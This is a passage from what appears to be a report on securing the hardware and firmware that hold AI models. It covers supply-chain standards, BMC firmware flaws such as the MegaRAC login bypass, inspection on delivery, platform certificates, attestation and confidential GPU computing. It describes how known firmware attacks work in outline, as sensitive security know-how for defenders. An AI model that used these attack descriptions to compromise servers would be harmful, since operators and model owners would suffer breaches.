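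NIST wrote the profile with SEMI's Semiconductor Manufacturing Cybersecurity Consortium, which has more than 60 member companies. Participants include chipmakers such as SK hynix, toolmakers, security vendors and government bodies. SEMI quotes one member describing it as a trusted setting where companies can share information about threats, vulnerabilities and countermeasures.

Much of the consortium's work aims to remove duplication. One of SEMI's working groups is trying to agree on a single reading of E187 and E188, including how to certify a machine. Without that, a toolmaker could satisfy one factory and fail at the next with the same product. Another is writing a universal checklist for assessing suppliers, so that a small company can answer one set of questions and show the results to all its customers. The group says that many suppliers are below the "cybersecurity poverty line",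 meaning they cannot afford basic protection. A checklist will reveal this but will not provide money for protection. The MKS attack showed how much a supplier's outage can cost, so a large customer could justify paying for some of that protection.

It makes sense for security vendors to help write standards because they know the attacks and have products that work on old machines. They also profit when a standard calls for more scanning. Chipmakers and toolmakers bear the resulting cost and downtime, so their involvement is a useful check on the vendors' financial interest.

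### NSA's hardware assurance guidance

The US National Security Agency's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* addresses trojans directly and defines three levels of assurance for custom chips in military systems. The level depends on how critical the chip is to its system and how much harm the country would suffer if that system failed or an enemy subverted it.

NSA's guidance first covered FPGAs, reconfigurable chips that also appear on AI server boards. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics FPGA LoA1 Best Practices*, written for the lowest level of assurance, covers attacks that exploit one available point of access, use public technology and cost little. On 25 August 2026 the agency extended its guidance to ASICs, chips designed for a particular purpose. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that NSA published a catalogue of threats in 18 categories and the first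 of three planned sets of best practices, also for the lowest level.

Military programmes must already use accredited suppliers unless they obtain a waiver. According to Rambus, the new guidance covers the steps that accredited suppliers don't. Under it, programmes should plan assurance from the start, examine licensed blocks and design software, restrict who can change design files, and set criteria that each file must meet before it moves to the next step. They can choose among several remedies for each threat.

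These rules do not bind companies that make accelerators for commercial data centres. They also fit such chips poorly, because the guidance mainly covers single-die packages, with multi-chip modules and 3D packaging outside its primary scope. A frontier developer could still use the threat catalogue to ask its chipmaker how it addresses each category of threat. If the developer expects well-funded state attackers, the lowest level will not be enough.

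### Components from rival states

An accelerator from Taiwan may sit in a server whose power supplies, cables or cooling equipment come from China. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, warns that China could tamper with these parts or stop selling them. IAPS recommends that Western governments map their dependence on Chinese parts and move production to places they trust more, but concedes that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. China has the same worry about American chips, as the H20 dispute showed.

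Buying from a second country protects well against a supply cut-off but poorly against tampering. In a hypothetical example, each supplier has a 10% chance of being unable to deliver in a given year and a 2% chance of shipping altered parts. Adding a second, independent supplier reduces the chance that neither delivers from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance that at least one ships altered parts from 2% to almost 4%. Sabotage would be limited because each supplier's parts would be in only some of the machines, but someone who wants to copy a model's weights may need only one machine.

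Replacing a supplier in a hostile state with one in a friendly state reduces the risk of tampering, because a government can put pressure on companies in its territory. It does not remove the risk. The people accused of stealing TSMC's secrets worked in Taiwan, and one was employed by the local branch of a Japanese company. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Security Now Depends On Widening Supply Chain*, Steve Carlson of the design software company Cadence says that moving production back to the United States does not in itself create trust either. Two apparently separate suppliers may also buy the same component from one Chinese factory, so a supply chain map has to include the suppliers' own suppliers.

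The supply of AI accelerators is hard to diversify because nearly all the leading designs depend on TSMC. Governments cannot easily build their own alternative either. Victoria Coleman, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Semiconductor Engineering that the government had tried dedicated trusted foundries, but that orders for ten devices a year can't keep a factory running. She preferred to pay commercial factories for extra safeguards on selected orders.

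Operators have more choice over the rest of the server. They should begin with parts that contain firmware or connect to a network, such as power controllers and cooling systems with remote management, because an attacker can do the most with them. A steel rack from China gives an attacker almost no way to steal a model, though it can delay construction if it fails to arrive.

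## Keeping server and accelerator firmware genuine

An operator has to keep a server's firmware genuine through every update from its suppliers. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018) divides the defence into protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering from them quickly and securely.

Earlier NIST guides covered only the code that starts the host. Regenscheid's 2017 draft of SP 800-193 extended the same requirements to GPUs, network cards, storage controllers and BMCs, because losing one of them can leave a server permanently unable to start. The draft calls a server "resilient" only if every device it needs for full operation meets all the guidelines. A supplier that claims to follow SP 800-193 should therefore be able to say which devices the claim covers.

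Reconfigurable chips such as FPGAs and CPLDs sometimes cannot check a signature. In that case, the draft requires only that the hardware detect when their configuration fails to load. A malicious configuration that loads properly would pass. The GB200 tray has seven reconfigurable chips, so a buyer should ask how each one checks its configuration.

### One update, from the maker to the machine

Suppose a BMC runs firmware version 7, which has a security flaw in its login code that the maker fixed in version 8.

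The maker signs version 8 so that the BMC can distinguish it from an altered copy. If a thief steals the signing key, the maker needs a way to replace the matching public key in every BMC it has sold. The draft allows replaceable keys but warns that they give attackers something else to tamper with.

Each device verifies its own firmware updates, so the computer that delivers them does not have to be trusted. An attacker who controls the download site cannot get an altered file past this check, but can withhold an update and leave the vulnerability it fixes open. The owner also has to authorise the installation. Otherwise, anyone who can reach the baseboard management controller (BMC) could install genuine firmware at a bad time, such as during a training run.

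The BMC must verify the signature before the new version takes effect. It can check the file in working memory and then write it to flash, or write it to a spare area and switch over after the check. There must also be no other way to write to that flash, because an attacker could use it to bypass the signature check.

Version 7 also has a valid signature, so the BMC needs rollback protection, such as Caliptra's version counter, to keep an attacker from reinstalling it. Owners sometimes have a good reason to go back, for example when version 8 keeps crashing. The draft suggests allowing this only when someone is physically at the machine, which is practical for one server but would require visiting 1,800 compute trays for 100 GB200 racks.

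The power may fail halfway through a firmware write, or an attacker may find a way to damage the flash. The BMC should therefore check its stored firmware at every start, because otherwise it would run altered firmware. It should also keep a genuine backup, protected separately from the running copy, or the owner may have to send the board back to the manufacturer.

The backup firmware must also be recent. If it is still version 7, recovery restores the vulnerability and the attacker can return, a cycle the draft warns about. Recovery can also overwrite evidence of an attack, so the device should first save the altered image if it can.

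### What NVIDIA found in one BMC

All of these steps can work perfectly and still deliver firmware that is genuine but badly written. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes a study by the company's offensive security team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses. The team took a BMC firmware package in common use in data centres and worked out how it functioned from the finished image, without the source code. It found 18 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for nine attacks. NVIDIA does not say how many belong to each class, but it describes these:

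| Class | What the team found | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Login secrets | Response times gave away usernames, a weakness known since 2013 leaked password hashes, and the keys to encrypted passwords were stored beside them | Guess passwords offline, or read the whole user database |
| Management interfaces | An undocumented function gave anyone with a BMC login access to the memory of a management program | Turn on hidden features and copy sensitive files |
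| Memory errors | The login code copied input without checking its length | Run code on the BMC without logging in |
| Routes to the host | The BMC could change the host's start-up options and write to its flash | Take over the host's operating system and disable Secure Boot |

Secure Boot is a UEFI feature that prevents unsigned operating systems from starting. The team disabled it by changing stored settings, without needing to alter the UEFI code. For this reason, SP 800-193 also covers such settings, which it calls "critical data".

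The firmware also lacked defences that have been standard on ordinary computers for years, such as loading code at unpredictable memory addresses, which would have made the memory errors much harder to exploit.

The study is strong evidence about this package because the team carried out the attacks. It is weaker evidence about BMCs in general, and the test server was easy to attack because Secure Boot was off and the disk was unencrypted. Even so, it is the only source Guo and Tomlinson cite for the specific BMC weaknesses they list.

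NVIDIA advises operators to keep BMCs on an isolated network, install fixes promptly and watch for unexpected logins or changes to firmware and settings. It also advises them to ask suppliers how they build and test BMC firmware, and to insist that suppliers add the memory defences it lacks. Operators can take the first three steps alone, but need the supplier's cooperation for the last two.

### One supplier's flaw in many brands

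The firmware that NVIDIA studied came from American Megatrends (AMI), a company that few server buyers deal with directly. AMI also writes MegaRAC, BMC software that many server makers adapt and sell under their own names. In late 2024 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, found a way to bypass MegaRAC's login (CVE-2024-54085).

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes an authentication flaw in MegaRAC, which can accept commands without a password if they come from the server's own host. MegaRAC identified a command's source from a field that the sender could fill in, so an outsider could pose as the host and create an administrator account. The attacker could then control the server, replace its firmware, keep it restarting endlessly or possibly damage it by raising the voltage. Eclypsium rated the flaw's severity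 10 out of 10 for BMCs exposed to the internet and 9.6 for those reachable only from a neighbouring network. It found roughly 1,000 exposed BMCs that might be vulnerable.

Network World lists AMD, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Huawei, NVIDIA and Supermicro among the companies known to use MegaRAC, though not necessarily all their products had the flaw. Eclypsium confirmed it on an Asus server and on HPE's Cray XD670, which is used for AI, and identified it in an ASRock Rack device by analysing the code. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's record of the flaw, also lists nine NetApp models. Dell was not affected because it uses its own BMC software.

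Each server maker had to build AMI's fix into its own firmware, test it and publish an update before operators could begin their own testing and schedule the downtime.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | AMI releases its fix to server makers |
| 18 March | Eclypsium publishes the details, with code that demonstrates the attack |
| 20 March | HPE releases an update for the Cray XD670 |
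| 17 April | Lenovo releases its update |
| 25 June | CISA adds the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited |
| 16 July | Deadline for US federal agencies to act |

The demonstration code was public two days before HPE's customers had a fix and 30 days before Lenovo's did. In June, Network World reported that some companies were still waiting for complete patches.

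According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, this was the first BMC flaw on CISA's list. Ars Technica's *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* notes that CISA gave no details of the attacks. The listing is good evidence that someone has used the flaw, but outsiders cannot tell how often, or whether the victims included AI data centres. Eclypsium's warnings about AI sites are plausible, though the company sells tools for detecting such flaws.

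### Fixes that did not hold

AMI had already fixed a similar login flaw in MegaRAC in 2023. Eclypsium found that the fix resolved the original problem, but that a new flaw with much the same effect had appeared. It could not tell whether the new flaw came from an incomplete fix or a change elsewhere in the code.

In January 2025 Supermicro fixed CVE-2024-10237, a flaw that NVIDIA had found in the way Supermicro's baseboard management controllers (BMCs) check new firmware. The BMC used a table inside the uploaded file to determine which parts of the file the signature covered, so an attacker with administrator access could make the check skip altered code. In September 2025 the firmware security company Binarly showed that attackers could bypass the fix and reported a second, related flaw.

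The bypass undermines the signature check itself, because a BMC with this flaw can report malicious firmware as validly signed. After a serious flaw, an operator should ask the supplier who retested the fix and whether the testers looked for other attacks with the same result.

### Independent review under SAFE

Most operators cannot do that testing themselves because they lack the source code and staff. In 2023, the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data centre hardware designs, set up the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme to have specialists do it.

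The device maker hires a reviewer from OCP's approved list, which includes the security firms NCC Group and IOActive. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from NCC Group's side. The reviewer starts with a threat model (an account of who might attack the device and how), then examines the firmware at one of three depths. Scope 1 covers flaws that could compromise a component, Scope 2 adds how components interact, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks. The maker gets a detailed private report, fixes what it can and sends the firmware back for a retest.

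The public sees only a short report. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* describes it as a signed file that identifies the device and the firmware version by hash and gives a severity score for each finding. The maker decides whether and when to publish it. A missing report may mean that no review took place, or that the maker is still working on fixes or did not like the results. IOActive says makers can share unpublished findings with cloud customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a large buyer should ask for them.

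A SAFE review has no pass or fail result. Kondziela and colleagues say it assures buyers only that a review took place and followed a common method. The Open Compute Project uses stronger language, listing a device as an "approved product" once the reviewer has submitted the report, and Microsoft describes the reviewer's statement as attesting to the component's quality. But a maker can publish a report that still lists unresolved flaws and claim the endorsement, so it is safer to assume only that the review was done and followed the common method.

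The endorsement also covers only one version of the firmware, so the next release needs another review, though the reviewer can concentrate on what has changed. A buyer should compare the hash in the report with that of the installed firmware, check which scope the reviewer used and read the open findings. NCC Group's 2023 review of Caliptra was part of this programme.

SAFE did not originally specify what device makers should build. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that OCP filled this gap in January 2026 with SOLID, a set of security requirements for particular kinds of device. A buyer can now ask for a device that meets SOLID and for a SAFE report on its firmware.

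### Checks an operator can run

The cheapest protection is a separate management network. Cloudflare says its management networks can be reached only from within each data centre. Separation from the internet is not enough if every BMC can still contact every other one. Eclypsium points out that an administrator's workstation that can reach one BMC can probably reach them all, and that attacking a thousand takes no more effort than attacking one. The operator should divide the network into small sections, block traffic between BMCs and limit which BMCs each workstation can reach.

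An attacker could exploit the MegaRAC flaw from the host as well as over the network, so a company that rents out bare-metal servers is also exposed to its own customers, who control the host. A firewall on the management network can't block an attack from the host, because the traffic doesn't pass through it. The rental company should ask its supplier whether the connection between host and BMC can be switched off, and should treat flaws of this kind as urgent even if its BMCs are well isolated.

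The operator next inventories firmware versions. The compute trays in 100 GB200 racks have 59,400 entries, but identical trays should match, so a program can compare each tray with a single list of expected versions and report the exceptions. Matching versions to known flaws is harder because server makers use their own version numbers. NVD lists the vulnerable MegaRAC releases as 12.0 up to but not including 12.7, and 13.0 up to but not including 13.5, while the affected firmware on HPE's Cray XD670 had numbers such as 1.17. Supermicro's *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025), which deals with a different AMI flaw, lists the fix as version 2.3 on two boards and 1.5 on another. The operator therefore needs the server maker's advisory for each model. If the advisory is unclear, the operator can ask the manufacturer, as Cloudflare did with Quanta, which found that some of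 Cloudflare's installed versions were vulnerable and others were not.

The operator should also write down its signature policy: which keys its devices accept, who may authorise an update, and the oldest version allowed on each component. It can test the policy on a spare server by trying to install an altered image and an old, vulnerable one. The server should refuse both. The policy should require Secure Boot and a password on the UEFI settings, because NVIDIA found that without the password, someone who controls the BMC can turn Secure Boot off.

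Firmware reports its own version number, so malicious firmware can report the number the operator expects. To detect this, the operator has to compare the stored code with a known good image from the maker. It should read the flash by a route that does not depend on the suspect firmware, such as a separate root-of-trust chip or, for a few sample machines, a reader attached to the board. Some areas of the flash hold settings that legitimately differ between servers, so a simple hash comparison that included them would fail even on genuine machines. The operator should check these areas against its approved configuration, because an attacker may have changed only a setting, for example by disabling Secure Boot.

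## Inspecting equipment on delivery

An operator should run its first firmware checks when a server arrives, before connecting it to the main network or loading a model onto it. Someone may have altered the server at the factory, swapped it in a warehouse or opened it in transit, as the NSA did with network equipment. Checking on delivery also lets the operator refuse the server while that is still easy.

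### From the loading dock to the first power-on

A careful operator takes each delivery through these steps:

1. The supplier closes every crate with numbered seals that show signs of opening. It sends the seal and serial numbers separately from the goods, so that a thief on the route cannot change both.
2. At the loading dock, staff compare the seals and the serial number on each chassis with the supplier's list.
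3. They look for scratched screws, replaced labels and other signs of tampering. They open or X-ray some of the machines and compare the boards with a known good one.
4. They connect the server to a quarantine network, from which it cannot reach other machines, and start it from the operator's own clean operating system.
5. They check the certificates stored in the machine against the maker's records, and the installed parts against the certified list.
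6. They compare the firmware with the maker's reference values.
7. They test the memory, links and accelerators, including a long run at full load.
8. They add the server to the inventory if it passes and keep it in quarantine if it fails.

A long test run matters because counterfeit chips can work well enough to pass a quick inspection. Tom's Hardware describes faults that show up only under heavy load or weeks later, and gives a swapped voltage regulator as a possible cause.

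A failed check often has an innocent explanation, such as a technician having replaced a memory module or the operator having loaded the wrong manufacturer's certificates. The operator should ask the supplier about the failure, but should copy the machine's firmware and logs before wiping or returning the machine, since they may be the only evidence of an attack. It should also recheck the other machines in the shipment.

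### Platform certificates

The fifth step depends on platform certificates. A platform certificate is a list of a machine's parts, signed by the machine's maker. The maker ties the certificate to a security chip in the machine, usually a trusted platform module (TPM), which holds a secret key that never leaves the chip. Without this tie, an attacker could copy a genuine certificate from one server to another.

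Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, tried this out for NIST, first on laptops and then on server hardware from Dell, HPE and Intel. They started the Dell and HPE servers over the network from a prepared operating system and ran each maker's checking tool there. Dell's tool works like this:

1. It reads the certificate from the server's BMC and checks that the signature leads back to Dell.
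2. It sends the BMC a challenge that only the holder of the matching private key can answer. A copied certificate fails here.
3. It lists the parts now in the server and compares them with the certificate, which also records the identities of the BMC and the TPM.
4. It reports any swapped or missing part as a mismatch, and logs what the factory installed and what is there now.

The tool stops if either of the first two checks fails, because the parts list is then useless. The tool needs no network connection, so it can check a machine in quarantine.

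Most parts report their own model and serial number, so a good counterfeit could report the number on the certificate. Seagate's drives in the same project were harder to imitate because each had its own keys. The server sent a drive a fresh challenge, checked the signed reply, and then requested signed hashes of the drive's firmware. Operators should want accelerators and network cards to support the same checks. These checks would still miss an extra chip that does not identify itself to the server, like the one described in Bloomberg's Supermicro story, because it would not appear in the inventory.

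To test whether Intel's tool would detect a mismatch, Diamond and colleagues gave it another machine's parts file, and then the wrong platform certificate. The tool rejected both. This is good evidence that the method catches mix-ups and crude swaps. It is weaker evidence that the method would catch skilled attackers, because they did not ask anyone to try to defeat the system, and they describe it as a prototype. The equipment they list includes no AI accelerators.

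Every replacement part causes a mismatch with the factory's certificate. The owner can record an approved change in a "delta" certificate that refers back to the original. Dell instead had its own technicians generate a new parts list, which Dell then signed. Large AI sites constantly replace failed hardware, so they need one of these methods from the start. They also need to inspect spare parts as carefully as new servers.

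A certificate for a whole chip may also reveal little about the dies inside it. TechWorks' *Securing the Silicon Supply Chain* (2026), an article from Siemens, argues that each die's origin should be verified before a packaging plant joins it to others. Otherwise a recycled or altered die could enter the package unnoticed. An operator cannot do this check at the loading dock and has to ask the chipmaker whether it was done.

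### Bills of materials

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists a product's physical parts. It usually covers a whole product model, whereas a platform certificate covers one machine. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists software components, including firmware, and the components inside them. Operators mainly use these lists to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects their equipment, but they can also use the lists on delivery.

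CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued in July with 17 partners, sets out what an SBOM should contain. New items include a hash of each component and the signature of whoever wrote the SBOM. The operator can compare each hash with the file on the machine.

As with signed firmware, a valid signature on the list does not show that its contents were correct when it was signed. The list's author may be a different company from the one that made the component, and may never have had the finished file. CISA therefore asks authors to mark which information they don't know and which they are withholding, and to state at what stage they made the list. The stage matters because attackers can add code while a company is turning its source code into a finished program. A list made from the source code would miss the added code, but one made from the finished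 program might include it.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on bills of materials for AI systems. It sorts the information into seven groups:

- the list itself, such as its author, date and signature
- the AI system as a whole
- the models in it, including a hash of each model's files
- the datasets
- the infrastructure
- security measures
- measures of security and performance

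The guidance is voluntary and deals mostly with models and data. It lists firmware as one example of infrastructure software, and covers hardware only through a link to an existing HBOM, whose contents it does not specify. A supplier without an HBOM can therefore leave out the accelerators, boards and power supplies and still follow the guidance. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also says that a list alone is not enough to improve security, and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

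A server maker's hardware bill of materials (HBOM) can be wrong even if its signature is valid and the maker listed in good faith what it ordered. For example, the HBOM might name a voltage regulator from a well-known company when a distributor delivered an older part with a new label. Someone has to compare the HBOM with the machine, using hashes for firmware, keys for chips that have them, and physical or electrical tests for everything else.

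### Counterfeit and relabelled accelerators

Osborne (2026) warns in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. Some of the clearest cases involve products cheaper than data centre accelerators. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese authorities seized more than 40,000 fake NVIDIA GPUs that sellers had relabelled as newer models, and that such scams tend to target uninformed consumers. It considers a relabelling ring that police broke up in Shenzhen more dangerous, because the ring allegedly sold its chips to other suppliers, who could have unknowingly built them into their own products.

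In most documented cases of deception involving data centre accelerators, smugglers disguise genuine chips as something else. Introl, a data centre services company, describes an American case in which a company agreed to buy 7,032 H100 and H200 GPUs for about $161 million. Workers in a New Jersey warehouse replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a fictional brand, "SANDKYAN", and the GPUs appeared in the paperwork as "adapter modules".

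According to 3DTested, security camera images from the Supermicro smuggling case, which Fortune (2026) puts at $2.5 billion, show workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from real servers to dummies. Loading dock staff should therefore check the serial number on the label against the one read from the hardware and against the machine's certificate.

In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a buyer reported that two second-hand H100 cards, when queried, returned the device number of a different version of the H100. The cards were made for an ordinary PCIe slot, but the number belonged to the SXM5 version, which fits a different kind of board. Both cards also had a warranty sticker over a screw, which the buyer had not seen on factory-sealed cards.

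Someone in the thread recommended NVIDIA's attestation software, which can show that the chip is a genuine H100, but added that a chip removed from an SXM5 module and soldered to a PCIe card would still pass. Attestation identifies the chip but reveals little about the board around it, where a rebuilder may have fitted poor power components or an attacker may have added something. Nobody in the thread established what had happened to the cards.

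None of these cases involves a fake accelerator that worked like the real one. Very few companies could make such a chip, so a buyer of data centre hardware is probably more likely to receive a genuine chip that is used, damaged or rebuilt. Buying from the maker or an approved seller avoids much of this risk. Thiergart and colleagues recommend keeping lists of qualified sellers and manufacturers for that purpose.

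### How many machines to inspect

Physical inspection is slow, so operators usually examine a sample. If a share *p* of a large delivery is bad and staff inspect *n* machines chosen at random, then

chance of finding at least one bad machine = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 1% bad machines, the chance of finding nothing in 299 inspections is 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

| Share of bad machines | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one in 300 inspections |
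|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

The formula slightly overstates the number of inspections needed for small deliveries. If ten machines in a delivery of 1,000 are bad, 258 inspections are enough. The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every bad machine. If an X-ray reveals only half of them, the number of inspections needed rises from 299 to 598.

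Inspecting a sample of the equipment is a good way to find counterfeits, because people who make them for money want to sell many. It works less well against a spy, who may need to alter only one machine. If an attacker has altered one server out of 10,000, inspecting 300 gives a 3% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require inspecting 9,500, so the operator might as well inspect them all.

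Every machine should go through the automated checks: certificates, parts lists, firmware comparison, attestation of each accelerator, and the load test. Staff should also check every seal and serial number, which takes little time. These checks can find one altered machine among thousands if the alteration affects something they measure.

The operator can limit slow or destructive inspections to a sample of machines. These include opening the chassis, taking X-rays, running electrical tests, reading flash memory with an external device and examining chips under an electron microscope. The operator should choose the sample itself, at random and after delivery, so that the supplier cannot prepare those machines. It should also add any machine it has reason to suspect. The NIST controls underlying the SL5 draft list changes in packaging, specifications, factory location or seller as reasons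 to inspect.

A board carrying a silent implant that did not affect firmware or performance would pass every automated check and probably not be in the sample chosen for closer inspection. An operator that seriously expects such an implant has to X-ray nearly all its equipment. Most others are better off spending on sealed transport and on blocking outgoing connections.

### Acceptance tests for accelerators

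The SL5 draft's three acceptance tests ask whether an accelerator's security features work as the maker promised. Thiergart and colleagues specify the results they want but not the method, so the middle column here is one reasonable way to get them:

| Feature | What the operator does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | Puts a known pattern in protected memory, then tries to read it from the host with full administrator rights | The host cannot read the pattern |
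| Attestation | Sends a fresh random number, asks for a signed statement and checks it against the maker's certificate and reference values | The signature is valid, the statement includes the number and the measurements match |
| Firmware verification | Offers the accelerator unsigned firmware and a slightly altered copy of a signed version | The accelerator rejects both |

The draft calls for these tests on a sample but doesn't give its size. Testing a few units is enough to reveal a design flaw, because every unit has it, but will probably miss a single accelerator on which somebody has switched off a protection. Attestation may reveal that change, since a chip's measurements can include its debugging state, so the operator should run that test on every unit.

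Passing the memory isolation test shows only that the host failed to read the chip's memory by the routes the operator tried. An NVIDIA Blackwell GPU might pass even though its isolation depends on the host processor, a dependence the draft does not accept. The operator should also ask the maker which component controls the isolation, and repeat the test with the host processor's protection switched off.

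For critical hardware, the draft adds physical inspection before first use and at intervals afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The NIST control behind the three acceptance tests also calls for a new assessment before any modification or update. An operator can set aside a few accelerators and test each new firmware version on them before installing it on the rest.

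## Proving a machine's state before a model is loaded

A server that passed its acceptance tests may be running different firmware a month later, so someone has to check it again before it receives a model. Attestation lets them do this remotely. The model's owner keeps the files encrypted and sends the decryption key only to a machine whose signed report passes every check, so a machine that fails cannot decrypt the model. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, warns that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs results where nobody looks.

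### One request, message by message

Suppose a developer rents a server with eight NVIDIA accelerators and wants to run a secret model on it. The operator controls the server's hypervisor, the software that divides a machine into virtual machines. The developer therefore uses a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment big enough for a whole operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The developer keeps the model's decryption key on a verifier, a computer at its own site. On an Intel server the exchange goes roughly like this:

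1. The operator copies the encrypted model to the server and starts the developer's virtual machine. Intel's trusted firmware records a measurement of the machine's initial contents.
2. The virtual machine generates a new pair of keys and contacts the verifier, which replies with a fresh random number, the challenge.
3. The processor produces a report containing the virtual machine's measurement, the processor's firmware versions, the challenge and a hash of the new public key. Intel software in a protected area of the processor signs it.
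4. The virtual machine passes the challenge to each accelerator. Each one returns its own measurements and the challenge, signed with a private attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the nine signatures. It follows each chain of certificates from the attestation key up to a root certificate from Intel or NVIDIA, which it already holds, and confirms that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
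6. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions in each accelerator's report, fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. Every one has to match.
7. The verifier applies the developer's policy, which might require a minimum firmware version, eight accelerators in confidential mode and no debugging access.
8. If everything passes, the verifier encrypts the model key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The virtual machine decrypts the model and loads it onto the accelerators over encrypted links.

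*EnclaveX* (2026), a research paper on confidential AI, describes the accelerator's part of this exchange and notes that the order of messages can vary.

### What the checks catch and miss

Suppose version 8 of the accelerator's firmware fixes a serious flaw in version 7. The verifier might receive any of these reports:

| Report | Challenge | Signature | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
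| From a sound machine on version 8 | Fresh | Valid | Match version 8 | Pass |
| A copy of yesterday's report | Old | Valid | Match version 8 | Fail |
| From a machine with altered firmware | Fresh | Valid | No match | Fail |
| From a machine still on version 7 | Fresh | Valid | Match version 7 | Fail only if the policy requires version 8 |
| From a machine with altered firmware, checked against a false reference value | Fresh | Valid | Match | Pass |
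| Forged with a stolen attestation key | Fresh | Valid | Whatever the attacker chose | Pass |

Old firmware is genuine, so its maker has published reference values for it too. The developer therefore has to raise the minimum version it accepts whenever a serious flaw becomes public. On 11 August 2026, for example, Intel (2026) released updates for TDX firmware flaws that it rated high severity. Until the operator has installed such an update everywhere, the developer must either accept the risk or leave unpatched machines idle.

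AMD derives each processor's attestation key from a secret seed and the firmware versions, so that a processor running old firmware cannot sign as if it were running a newer version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts this seed from EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. An attacker with the seed can calculate the key for any firmware version and pass off a vulnerable machine as an updated one.

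An intruder in the verifier can insert a false reference value, but the verifier will catch this if it checks the maker's signature on the reference file. That check won't catch attackers who alter the firmware before the maker signs it, as attackers did with SolarWinds' software, because the published value then matches the malicious code. The verifier's own software can also be faulty. In August, Intel (2026) fixed a flaw in its verification library that could leave customers with too little detail to judge a platform's security.

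The challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but the attacker can still relay a new one by forwarding the challenge to an uncompromised machine elsewhere and returning its answer. The public key in step 3 is meant to make relaying useless, since only the virtual machine that generated it can decrypt the model key. This protection is difficult to implement correctly. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The flaw affected the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. SC Media traces it to a protocol that checks what software a server runs but not where the server is. A careful policy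 therefore also lists the individual processors and accelerators the developer expects to use.

A passing report describes only the code the machine started. If an attacker takes over a running program an hour later, the report will not show it.

### What confidential mode protects

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the virtual machine's protection to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the two exchange encrypted data through a shared buffer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that this mode encrypts data on the PCIe link, commands from the host, and data that GPUs exchange over NVLink.

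Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in the accelerator's memory. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say instead that this memory is not encrypted and that a hardware firewall blocks outside access to it. Yin and Wang are probably right, because accelerators run at almost full speed in confidential mode and Asad and Grunseid's own list of encrypted paths omits the memory. A thief would have to get past the firewall or tap the memory inside the chip's package, which is much harder than tapping a cable.

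The protection still depends heavily on the host processor. The virtual machine receives the model key, decrypts the files, checks the accelerators and sends them work. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can read the model, and encrypting the links does not help because the virtual machine is at one end of them. For this reason, the SL5 draft calls for accelerators that can protect a model without relying on the host.

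Each accelerator signs its own report, so the developer in the example has to check eight reports as well as the processor's. On Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, a customer who wanted to use several accelerators together had to take the server's whole connected group. Yin and Wang found that a Blackwell B300 server can instead be divided into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight, and they ran two customers' groups side by side.

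Attestation of these groups is incomplete. The operator's Fabric Manager software programs the switches that carry NVLink traffic, and a customer cannot check that software or the routes it sets. Encryption should limit what misrouted traffic reveals, but the customer still has to trust the operator to configure the switches correctly. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs, so a buyer should ask whether its attestation covers the switches.

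### The cost in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the accelerator's own arithmetic. In Yin and Wang's test, a B300 kept 99.8% of its matrix multiplication speed. Most of the slowdown comes from traffic between the host and the accelerator, and between accelerators.

Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra delay for each command the host sent. In one test, the model handled eight requests at once, and each step produced one token (a piece of text, often part of a word) for each request. The software sent about 185 commands per step, which would add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds per step. Software that records the whole sequence of commands and submits it as one command avoids most of this delay.

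| Test | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | Serving an 8-billion-parameter model with standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | Serving a 72-billion-parameter model with patched software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
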